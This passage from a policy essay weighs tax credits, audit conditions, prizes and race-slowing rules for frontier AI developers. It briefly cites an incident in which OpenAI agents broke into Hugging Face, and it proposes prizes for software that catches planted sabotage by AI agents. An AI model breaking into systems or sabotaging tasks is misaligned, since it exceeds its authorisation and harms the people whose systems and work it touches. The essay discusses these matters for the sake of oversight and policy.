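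Grounds for a clawback should include filing false reports, refusing access to inspectors and abandoning promised work. Honestly reporting that a model is dangerous should not be grounds for one, or developers will have a reason to stop looking for dangers.

### Testing whether a condition binds

A condition on public support changes what a developer does only if the developer would not have met it anyway and the support is worth more than the cost of meeting it.

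Suppose Congress allowed expensing only for campuses that moved an extra 5 percent of their compute to safety work. On a $41 billion, one-gigawatt campus, replacing that much capacity would cost about $2.05 billion. The developer could deduct much of this, so the cost after tax would be closer to $1.7 billion. Expensing is worth about $0.6 billion, so the developer would give up the tax relief rather than move the compute.

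Now suppose a state attaches the same condition to a sales-tax exemption worth $1.6 billion.

| Support that depends on the condition | Value after tax | Cost of the extra 5 percent after tax | Largest increase in safety share it could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal expensing | $0.6 billion | $1.7 billion | Under 2 percentage points |
| Expensing and the state exemption | $1.9 billion | $1.7 billion | About 5.5 percentage points |

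Together the two tax breaks are just large enough for the developer to accept. An analyst who compared their after-tax value with the pre-tax cost of $2.05 billion would wrongly conclude that the developer would still refuse.

The result changes if chips or power are so scarce that the developer cannot replace the capacity. If the campus is all the compute it has, and the 5 percent comes out of capability research, Gan's formula implies that the developer would arrive about 0.6 months later. If its two rivals made no such change, its chance of winning would fall by about one percentage point. For a prize worth $200 billion, that is an expected loss of about $2 billion, which is enough to make the developer refuse both tax breaks. Most of this loss disappears if every competing developer accepts the condition.

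The effect also depends on how much of its compute a developer already gives to safety. A developer at 3.5 percent could reach a required total of 5 percent for about $0.5 billion, which is less than expensing is worth. A developer already at 5 percent would collect the relief without doing anything new.

The owner of a data centre claims the tax break, but its tenant may be the one training models. The law could therefore require a certificate from any frontier developer that rents the equipment. It should exempt other tenants, such as a hospital storing records, because they have no frontier safety research to expand.

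Conditions on tax relief are easier to enforce when they cost companies much less than the relief is worth. A company would be unlikely to give up $600 million to avoid a few million dollars of outside testing or a duty to report serious incidents. Tax relief may therefore be a good way to get safety information, even when it is too small to move much compute.

### A separate credit for safety research

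Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings (with sensitive details removed) and maintain a public policy for managing dangerous capabilities. The US Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme for ten years. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group was lobbying Republicans to include the credit in that year's tax bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

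The proposal's main example is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured to a new safety team. According to Arbel, the team received only 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after the announcement. Arbel compares a safety credit to the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for research on rare diseases. The companies already had money, but the credit gave them a reason to spend some of it on those diseases. The comparison is useful, but officials can identify a rare disease by counting patients, and they have no equally simple way to decide what counts as safety research.

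The details of the credit need work. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives a $10 million benefit. The paper then treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would save the developer only $2.1 million at the 21 percent corporate rate. A true credit would save it the full $10 million. The paper also suggests making the credit refundable or transferable so that an unprofitable developer could use it.

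The requirement to spend more than last year creates two further problems:

- **Paying for old work.** If a developer raises its spending from $39 million to $40 million, a 25 percent credit on the total pays $10 million for $1 million of new research. A credit on the increase alone would pay $250,000.
- **Rewarding growth instead of a shift towards safety.** If a developer's research compute quadruples in a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has recently done, it could cut safety from 6 to 2 percent of that compute and still use a third more for safety than before.

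Congress could pay only for research spending above a developer's three-year average and require that the share spent on safety not fall. A three-year average is a better baseline than the previous year's spending because a developer that expands its research this year does not raise next year's baseline by the full amount.

South Korea already has a tax credit that covers some safety-related work, but it doesn't favour that work over other AI research. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Expanded AI Tax Benefits... Tax Credits for K-Webtoon Production Costs* (2025), the government's tax plan lists "human-centered AI", which helps people understand how AI reaches its decisions, alongside generative AI. Research on either earns medium-sized and large companies a credit of 30 to 40 percent. A developer that moves staff from explaining models to building more powerful ones therefore loses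 no tax benefit.

In February 2026 South Korea also extended the credit to the cost of certain AI training data, as Bloomberg Tax's *South Korea Gazettes Presidential Decree* (2026) reports. This makes model development cheaper. Setting a higher credit rate for explainability than for generative AI would favour safety and require only a small legal change.

Arbel also suggests giving the tax credit to customers who choose AI services with a safety certificate, for example 10 percent of the price, which would give foreign developers a reason to meet US standards. But if every leading model obtained the certificate, the credit would become a general subsidy for using AI. It would cost about $10.5 billion a year on sales equal to OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in August 2026. To avoid this, the certificate would have to be strict enough that some popular models failed.

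### Audit duties in contracts

A government can impose requirements through contracts without changing the tax code. Crypto Briefing's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to mandate AI safety reviews* describes a May 2026 proposal under which frontier developers would have to show that their systems had been checked for misuse before competing for federal contracts.

The wording of contracts for public support could start from the White House accord. Its six signatories agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish what the auditors find. A contract could address both omissions by withholding payment until the auditor has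 reported and requiring a public summary of the findings.

The size of the contract limits what an agency can ask for. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, which is enough to justify a $5 million audit. But moving even 1 percent of Anthropic's compute to safety would cost about $400 million a year at its recent rate of spending, so the company would do better to turn down a contract that required it.

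The agency should choose the auditor, even if the developer pays. The audit should also cover the developer's most capable internal models, because the version the agency buys may be months behind them.

### Computing time reserved for safety

The Alignment Project is an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. Its partners include several governments, charities and AI companies. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, researchers can receive grants of up to £1 million, as well as cloud computing and access to commercial models.

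The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains how the fund chose its first recipients. More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. Staff checked every application against criteria including relevance and feasibility, and invited 101 teams to submit full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then selected 60, which shared £27 million. In one project, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

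This process is careful but small. The £27 million (about $36 million) would cover roughly eight hours of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. The funding has also been hard to plan around, because the institute first said that another round would open in the summer and now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

Reserving part of a public supercomputer for safety research would provide steadier support. Ten percent of the UK's Bristol machine would give researchers nearly 4.8 million chip-hours a year, about as much as 95 of the European fast-track awards for companies. The operator can see which jobs run on its chips, so it can catch some cases of other work relabelled as safety research that a tax inspector would miss.

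Reserved compute works less well when a frontier developer receives it. If a government lends a developer 1,000 chips for safety research, the developer can move 1,000 of its own chips from safety to capabilities. The loan agreement would have to stop the developer from reducing its own safety compute. Giving the chips to outside researchers is simpler, but they may still need the developer's help to study its models. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that federal programmes work with companies that can share both compute and frontier models.

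### Purchase commitments and prizes

In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to purchase a product that does not yet exist if it meets a technical specification. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, published in June 2026, commits £150 million to new chips for running AI models. The chips must outperform the best available hardware, so the commitment rewards performance. The same announcement includes £18 million for hardware security research.

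A government could use the same kind of contract to buy safety tools. For example, it could promise £10 million to each of the first five teams whose software detects at least 90 percent of planted sabotage attempts by AI agents, with no more than one false alarm in 10,000 harmless tasks. Without the false-alarm limit, useless software that flagged everything would qualify. Buying from five teams makes it less important to finish first, and testers could use new sabotage attempts for each team to discourage training for the test.

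The total in this example matches the £50 million that the Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) recommended for prizes and payments tied to technical milestones for AI assurance tools. These tools help people check whether an AI system is safe and reliable. The paper also recommended free public compute for the companies developing them. Milestone payments suit small companies better than a single final prize because the companies receive some money before the product is finished.

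The UK also has a £100 million programme for buying AI research and development from start-ups (UK government, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). Its stated aims include stronger cyber and national security, so safety tools could fit within it. In the US, a 2026 Senate bill would create prizes for solving difficult AI problems (Congress.wiki, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*). The prizes would end after five years. Whether they help safety depends on which problems officials choose.

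Arbel argues that governments should also award prestige, for instance through a presidential medal for safety research. He cites the Malcolm Baldrige award for quality, which carries no cash prize but led companies to improve their processes. He thinks companies can't easily fake prestige, but they could if a medal's judges relied on the companies' own evidence. Still, medals are cheap and don't fund more capability research.

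### How racing developers respond

Even genuine safety work can achieve less than expected because developers respond by going faster. Gan raises every developer's safety share and then lets developers choose their research share again. The table's second column applies his equations with research held at 50 percent of compute.

| Safety share | Probability of catastrophe if research stays at 50% | Research share when developers can respond | Probability of catastrophe when they respond |
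|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 65% | 59% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 46% | 75% | 53.6% |

Once safety research has removed much of the danger, another month of delay removes less, so developers have less reason to wait, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit. The remaining risk is high mainly because safety research has diminishing returns and the developers are still moving very fast. In the last row, they also leave no compute for customers, which a real developer could not afford.

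Better safety methods have a similar effect. Gan finds that producing 25 percent more knowledge from each month of safety research would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept their original speed. Developers instead raise research to 61 percent of compute, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements he tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Doubling the productivity of safety research still lowers the probability to 44 percent, more than raising the safety share fivefold does. This favours paying for methods that every developer can use, though nobody knows whether doubling productivity is possible.

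Governments can also punish unsafe developers instead of rewarding safe ones. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compare the two in a model with two developers. In each round, a developer either takes precautions or skips them and moves s times as fast. A developer that wins by skipping precautions loses everything with probability p. When the prize is large, the outcome depends on p:

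- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), developers choose to be safe.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), everyone would be better off if both were safe, but developers skip precautions.
- If p is below 1 − 1/s, skipping precautions is better for everyone.

When skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the middle range runs from 33 to 78 percent. Han and colleagues let careful developers punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down or reward a safe one by speeding it up, though either action also slows the developer that takes it. These represent actions such as reporting misconduct or sharing staff, and the model contains no taxes. Within the middle range, punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour more than rewards do. But strong punishment also discourages fast development when the risk is low and speed would benefit everyone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when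 nobody knows how large the risk is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

That advice needs adapting for frontier AI, because in their model a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. In Gan's model it destroys the whole industry, so a reward that makes a careful developer faster could increase the danger to everyone. Cash tied to safety work is therefore a better reward than more chips for general use. There is also a reason for governments to pay the rewards, since in the first model careful developers who don't reward others always do better than those who do, and rewards between companies remain rare.

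*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race of this kind with real players and found that they were much more likely to choose the unsafe option after a rival had just done so, while their own previous choice made little difference. A safety condition that one major developer refuses could therefore lose some of its effect on the developers that accept it.

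### Failures and their early signs

**Relabelled capability research.** A company could claim a safety subsidy for capability research by describing the same work differently, much as Meta reportedly claims the research credit for data centres it calls "pilot models". Arbel argues that companies have little reason to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy in this way, but relabelling does not require an elaborate scheme. Americans for Responsible Innovation's list of eight qualifying areas would make it easy, because the list includes research on how people and AI work together, which could cover ordinary product design. Officials should be suspicious if reported safety spending doubles while the number of safety researchers and published findings barely changes. Developers could register projects before the tax year begins, and reviewers could reject work that the company had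 already planned as part of a product.

An audit scheme has probably become a box-ticking exercise if every developer passes, the reports hardly change from year to year and no audit ever delays a release. The government could test the auditors directly by planting, say, 20 known faults in a set of models and asking each auditor to find them. If an auditor finds only five, its clean report on a real model is weak evidence that the model has no faults.

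**Rules that only large companies can meet.** A $5 million audit costs less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Large developers may welcome a rule that requires such audits, especially if they help write it. Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants* warns that a proposed US grant programme for safer AI could give industry too much influence over standards. A fall in the number of small applicants is an early sign that a rule is too expensive. Audit requirements could apply only above a level of training compute that a start-up would not reach by adapting an existing model, and a public laboratory could test smaller companies' products for free.

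## Slowing the race while keeping the public benefits

A developer can pass every safety audit and still put as much compute as it likes into building more capable models. To slow a race, a government has to limit the pace of development directly or reduce the rewards for being first. Either approach also delays some of the benefits people hope for from better AI.

### What the White House accord leaves out

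On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord has four layers: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers during both training and use, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.

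The signatories of a voluntary White House AI safety accord wrote, "We believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely," according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. She notes that the companies already followed several of the accord's practices. Mascellino reports that the practices could still be made law later. The accord carries no penalties for now, and Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

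None of the four layers limits the pace of AI development. A developer can double its research compute and still comply fully, so the racing hurdle in Gan's model stays at 8.3 percent a month. Making them compulsory would not change this. Congress could add a limit on research compute, which the outside auditors could also check.

### What one developer can achieve alone

Suppose one of Gan's three developers cuts its research from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent, the level that a common rule would set, and its two rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. A developer that makes a more modest cut, to 10 percent, likewise achieves only 30 percent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three.

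The careful developer finishes about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent.

If one developer slows down, its rivals may not. In a three-developer race, when one developer slows down slightly, the others do too only if the prize is more than three times what each survivor keeps. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times that amount. With a smaller prize, the others would speed up.

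### Comparing the ways to slow everyone

The table shows how several policies would affect the same race. The results for common rules come from Gan, and the others follow from his formulas. The tax row assumes that a 10 percent rise in the cost of compute cuts research compute by about 9 percent.

| Policy | Arrival, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 18 | 75% |
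| A 10 percent tax on all compute | 18.5 | 74% |
| The winner shares half of the prize equally among all three developers | 29 | 49% |
| A common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Each developer pays for the danger it adds for its rivals | 37 | 33% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

The 12-month rule achieves about 40 percent of the full rule's risk reduction with less than a quarter of the delay. That makes it a more realistic target for a government, although all these figures depend on the same guesses about danger.

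**A common rule on research compute.** Under the 12-month rule, each developer would put 7.7 percent of its compute into capability research. Limiting the share is simple, but it lets the developer with the most chips do the most research. Capping total research compute instead would let smaller developers catch up, which could make the race more intense if the rule lapsed. Developers might evade either limit by labeling research as customer use. Since antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree on such a limit themselves, a government would probably have to impose it.

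In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes one way to check compliance. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for other developers. The evaluators would not slow anyone down by themselves, but they could see whether a developer was keeping to a limit.

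A moderate tax on compute would achieve little because compute is growing so fast. To match the 12-month rule, a tax would have to cut research compute by about 85 percent. If purchases fall in proportion to the rise in cost, compute would have to become more than six times as expensive. Hospitals and universities would pay that higher price too. A tax on capability research alone would spare them, but it would need the same inspections as a common rule.

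A government could tax each developer for the danger that its speed creates for others, instead of taxing chips. At the slower pace in the table, a developer with an expected stake of $200 billion would pay about $3.7 billion for each month earlier that it arrived. That covers only the other developers' losses, and a tax that also covered the public's losses would be much larger. The government would have to collect the money in advance, because a catastrophe might leave nobody able to pay. Nobody can yet measure the danger well enough to set such a tax with confidence.

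### Racing at an expected loss

In Gan's model, developers slow down when the danger is high enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why some developers might not. It models two racers and identifies a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which both race even though each expects deploying its AI to leave it worse off.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, states the payoffs as follows:

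leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a safe artificial general intelligence, and S is the fraction of V that goes to the follower. π is the probability that the AI is safe, D is what each racer loses in a catastrophe, and I is the leader's investment.

Two thresholds follow. Leading becomes better than following when V exceeds the preemption threshold:

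I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The catastrophe cost does not appear here, because both racers would pay it. Leading becomes profitable in its own right when V exceeds the survival threshold:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose the investment is $100 billion, a catastrophe costs each racer $1 trillion, the AI is safe with a probability of 60 percent, and the follower gets 20 percent of the value. The preemption threshold is then $278 billion and the survival threshold is $1,042 billion. If the AI is worth $600 billion, the leader expects to lose $212 billion and the follower $328 billion, so both try to lead. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe enlarges the suicide region, because it raises the survival threshold to $1,875 billion and leaves the preemption threshold unchanged.

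The model predicts that smaller disasters will not stop the race either. Events since the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face give this prediction mixed support. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI have also said development needs to slow. But the companies have not agreed on any limit, and the article lists competition, profit and Trump's opposition among the obstacles.

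### Sharing the prize

In the $600 billion example, the suicide region disappears if the follower's share rises from 20 to about 44 percent. The two thresholds then meet at $1.5 trillion. One way to raise the follower's share is a windfall clause, a contract in which a company promises to share extremely large profits. Making the leader liable for a catastrophe also removes the region in the model, but only if the liability is at least twice the cost each racer would suffer.

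A tax could shrink the winner's prize without any money going to the losers. If it took half of the prize in Gan's model, the racing hurdle would fall from 8.3 to about 5.8 percent a month. Splitting that money equally among all three developers would lower the hurdle to 4.5 percent, because the losers would also have more to protect. The tax would have to fall on profits that only the winner earns, since an ordinary profits tax takes the same share from every developer.

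Paying companies that lose a race would be unpopular, and a promise to share would be hard to enforce if the winner became too powerful to sue. Governments also can't divide military dominance as easily as profits. Prize sharing is therefore better suited to a commercial race within one country.

### A fee on cooperation

Kapelko proposes to close the suicide region by making safety research more productive. A regulator would match developers that could gain by pooling compute, data or research findings. Such deals speed up development, so the regulator would charge a Pigouvian fee, equal to the expected harm the deal causes others. The fee would fund alignment research. Developers would join voluntarily because finding a partner and enforcing a deal themselves would cost more.

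The fee is the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the increase in its probability. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the AI's value grows by 20 percent a year and safety research removes the remaining danger at the same rate. A deal that makes both developers' projects 1 percent more valuable is worth a combined $12 billion to them. It also brings deployment forward by about five weeks and adds 0.8 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1 trillion, the fee is $8 billion, so both developers still benefit.

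If the loss is $2 trillion, the fee is $16 billion and nobody makes the deal. The size of the deal makes no difference, because the gain and the fee grow together. The scheme therefore raises no money when the danger is greatest. This is a serious weakness, and Kapelko's assumption of moderate fees hides it.

The scheme may also be too slow. The suicide region in this example closes when the AI is 97 percent likely to be safe. Raising that likelihood from 60 percent to 97 percent would take about 12 years at the assumed rate, or about five if the fund raised the rate by 10 percentage points every year. Kapelko proves that the region closes in finite time only if the funded research does little to improve capabilities. If the research improves capabilities too much, more deals make matters worse.

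### A cautious public developer

A government could also enter the race itself and spend more on safety than private companies do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include this among the policies that can improve welfare in some circumstances.

Whether a public developer lowers the overall risk depends on how private companies respond to it. Suppose a private winner has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a public winner has a 10 percent chance. If the public developer wins a quarter of the time, the overall risk falls to 32.5 percent. But if its entry makes private companies hurry, raising their risk to 50 percent, the overall risk is back at 40 percent.

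Gan's model gives some reason to expect that response, because a fourth developer raises the racing hurdle from 8.3 to 10.6 percent a month. Taking over an existing developer would avoid adding a competitor. The public developer would also need rules to keep it cautious when it fell behind, since a minister who had spent billions on it might want it to win.

### What a year's delay would cost

Slowing AI could lead to many deaths by delaying medical advances. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If better models would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying those models by a year would result in 6 million more deaths.

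Whether a delay is worth the lives lost to it depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the delay reduces its probability. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a delay that lowered its probability by more than 0.07 percentage points would save more lives than it lost. If a catastrophe would kill 80 million people, the reduction would have to be at least 7.5 points. The 12-month rule lowers the probability by 28 points in Gan's baseline, but someone who thinks the danger is small could reasonably reject the rule.

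Suppose improvements in frontier models add one percentage point to annual productivity growth. The US economy produces roughly $34 trillion a year, so delaying those improvements by a year would leave output about $340 billion lower in each later year. A common rule would offset part of this loss. Gan's 12-month version would raise customers' share of compute from 45 to about 87 percent, so more people could use existing models.

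How much slowing down weakens a country's defence depends mostly on what other countries do. If they slow down equally, no country loses its relative position, but otherwise a year could be enough to lose a lead.

### Getting more from existing models

Much of AI's benefit depends on things other than the next frontier model. Suppose better AI cuts drug discovery from three years to one, but trials and approval still take seven. Cutting a year from trials and approval would make up for the time patients lost to a one-year delay at the frontier. Amodei has called for the US drug regulator to speed up approval of drugs discovered by AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Governments could also pay for trial sites, laboratory equipment and medical datasets, which would help researchers use today's models without speeding up development of the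 next one.

Public services offer similar gains. An agency that connects a model to its case records, trains its staff and checks the results may save more time than one that simply buys a newer model. Nick Reese, a former US homeland-security official, suggested to Huamani and Chan that success in AI could be measured as it is for airlines, by whether planes arrive on time and don't crash. A government could apply this by paying for adoption only when a tool meets a reliability standard.

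Support for adoption still sends money to frontier developers, who may spend it on research. A subsidy available for any adequate model is safer than one reserved for the highest-ranked model, because it mostly raises the income of every developer that stays in business, whatever its rank. Governments could also favour small, specialised models for work such as reading scans or answering tax questions.

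These measures would not provide every benefit people hope to gain from AI. Some scientific problems may need models far more capable than today's, and patients who need those solutions would have to wait longer for them.

### If a foreign rival keeps going

American developers appear to be roughly four to six months ahead of their Chinese rivals. If American developers alone slowed by 12 months, a five-month lead would become a seven-month deficit. The US would then face the dangers of Chinese AI with less influence over how China developed or used it. Such a slowdown might not be justified even if it made an accident much less likely, because it could greatly increase the risk of domination by an authoritarian government.

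Anthropic argues on these grounds that democracies should not squander their lead in compute. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but democracies do risk losing their lead.

**Inspection could make mutual restraint possible.** Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much land and power. Proving what their chips are doing is much harder than finding them, and governments may refuse to admit a rival's inspectors. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends a UN process on verification that draws on decades of arms-control experience. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* warns that inspections become less reliable near the end of a race, when either side might win by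 briefly breaking the agreement. Sharing the gains from winning would reduce the temptation to do so.

**A limit can depend on what rivals do.** The US could adopt a cap that would lapse if China exceeded an equivalent one. It could also slow down before any agreement, using up part of its lead. In Gan's model, cutting research from 50 to 25 percent of compute delays arrival by about four months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent. If rivals did not speed up, a country five months ahead could accept that delay and still arrive first. But its lead would shrink to about one month, and if it had overestimated that lead, a rival could arrive first.

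**Rivals may be further behind than they appear.** Chinese developers have advanced partly by training on the outputs of American models. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy, and copying alone could not put them ahead. Export controls on chips would limit them further. This is good reason to doubt that each month of American restraint lets China catch up by a month, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on copying. More efficient algorithms also let followers do more with fewer chips.

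The case for a long delay by the US alone is therefore weak. A rule that applies to all US developers and uses up only part of the country's lead is easier to defend, especially if the US also offers to slow further when other countries do.

### The politics in late 2026

Some US politicians want much stricter limits than the White House accord sets. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Either ban would bind every American developer, but the narrower one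 could affect fewer of today's useful models. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should act before another serious incident.

Voters have been more successful at restricting data centres. On 3 November they sided against the industry in nearly all of 41 local measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). These restrictions may slow the growth of compute in some places, but companies can build elsewhere, and local limits on construction affect computing for hospitals as much as for frontier developers. Amodei thinks opposition to data centres largely expresses wider economic worries about AI, so the votes may not reflect support for slowing frontier research.

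World leaders at the UN also called for pacing and coordination in September. Aguirre (2026) welcomed this in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* but asked for practical solutions. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Countries would still have to decide whether the framework should limit the pace of development and who would inspect the companies and governments involved.
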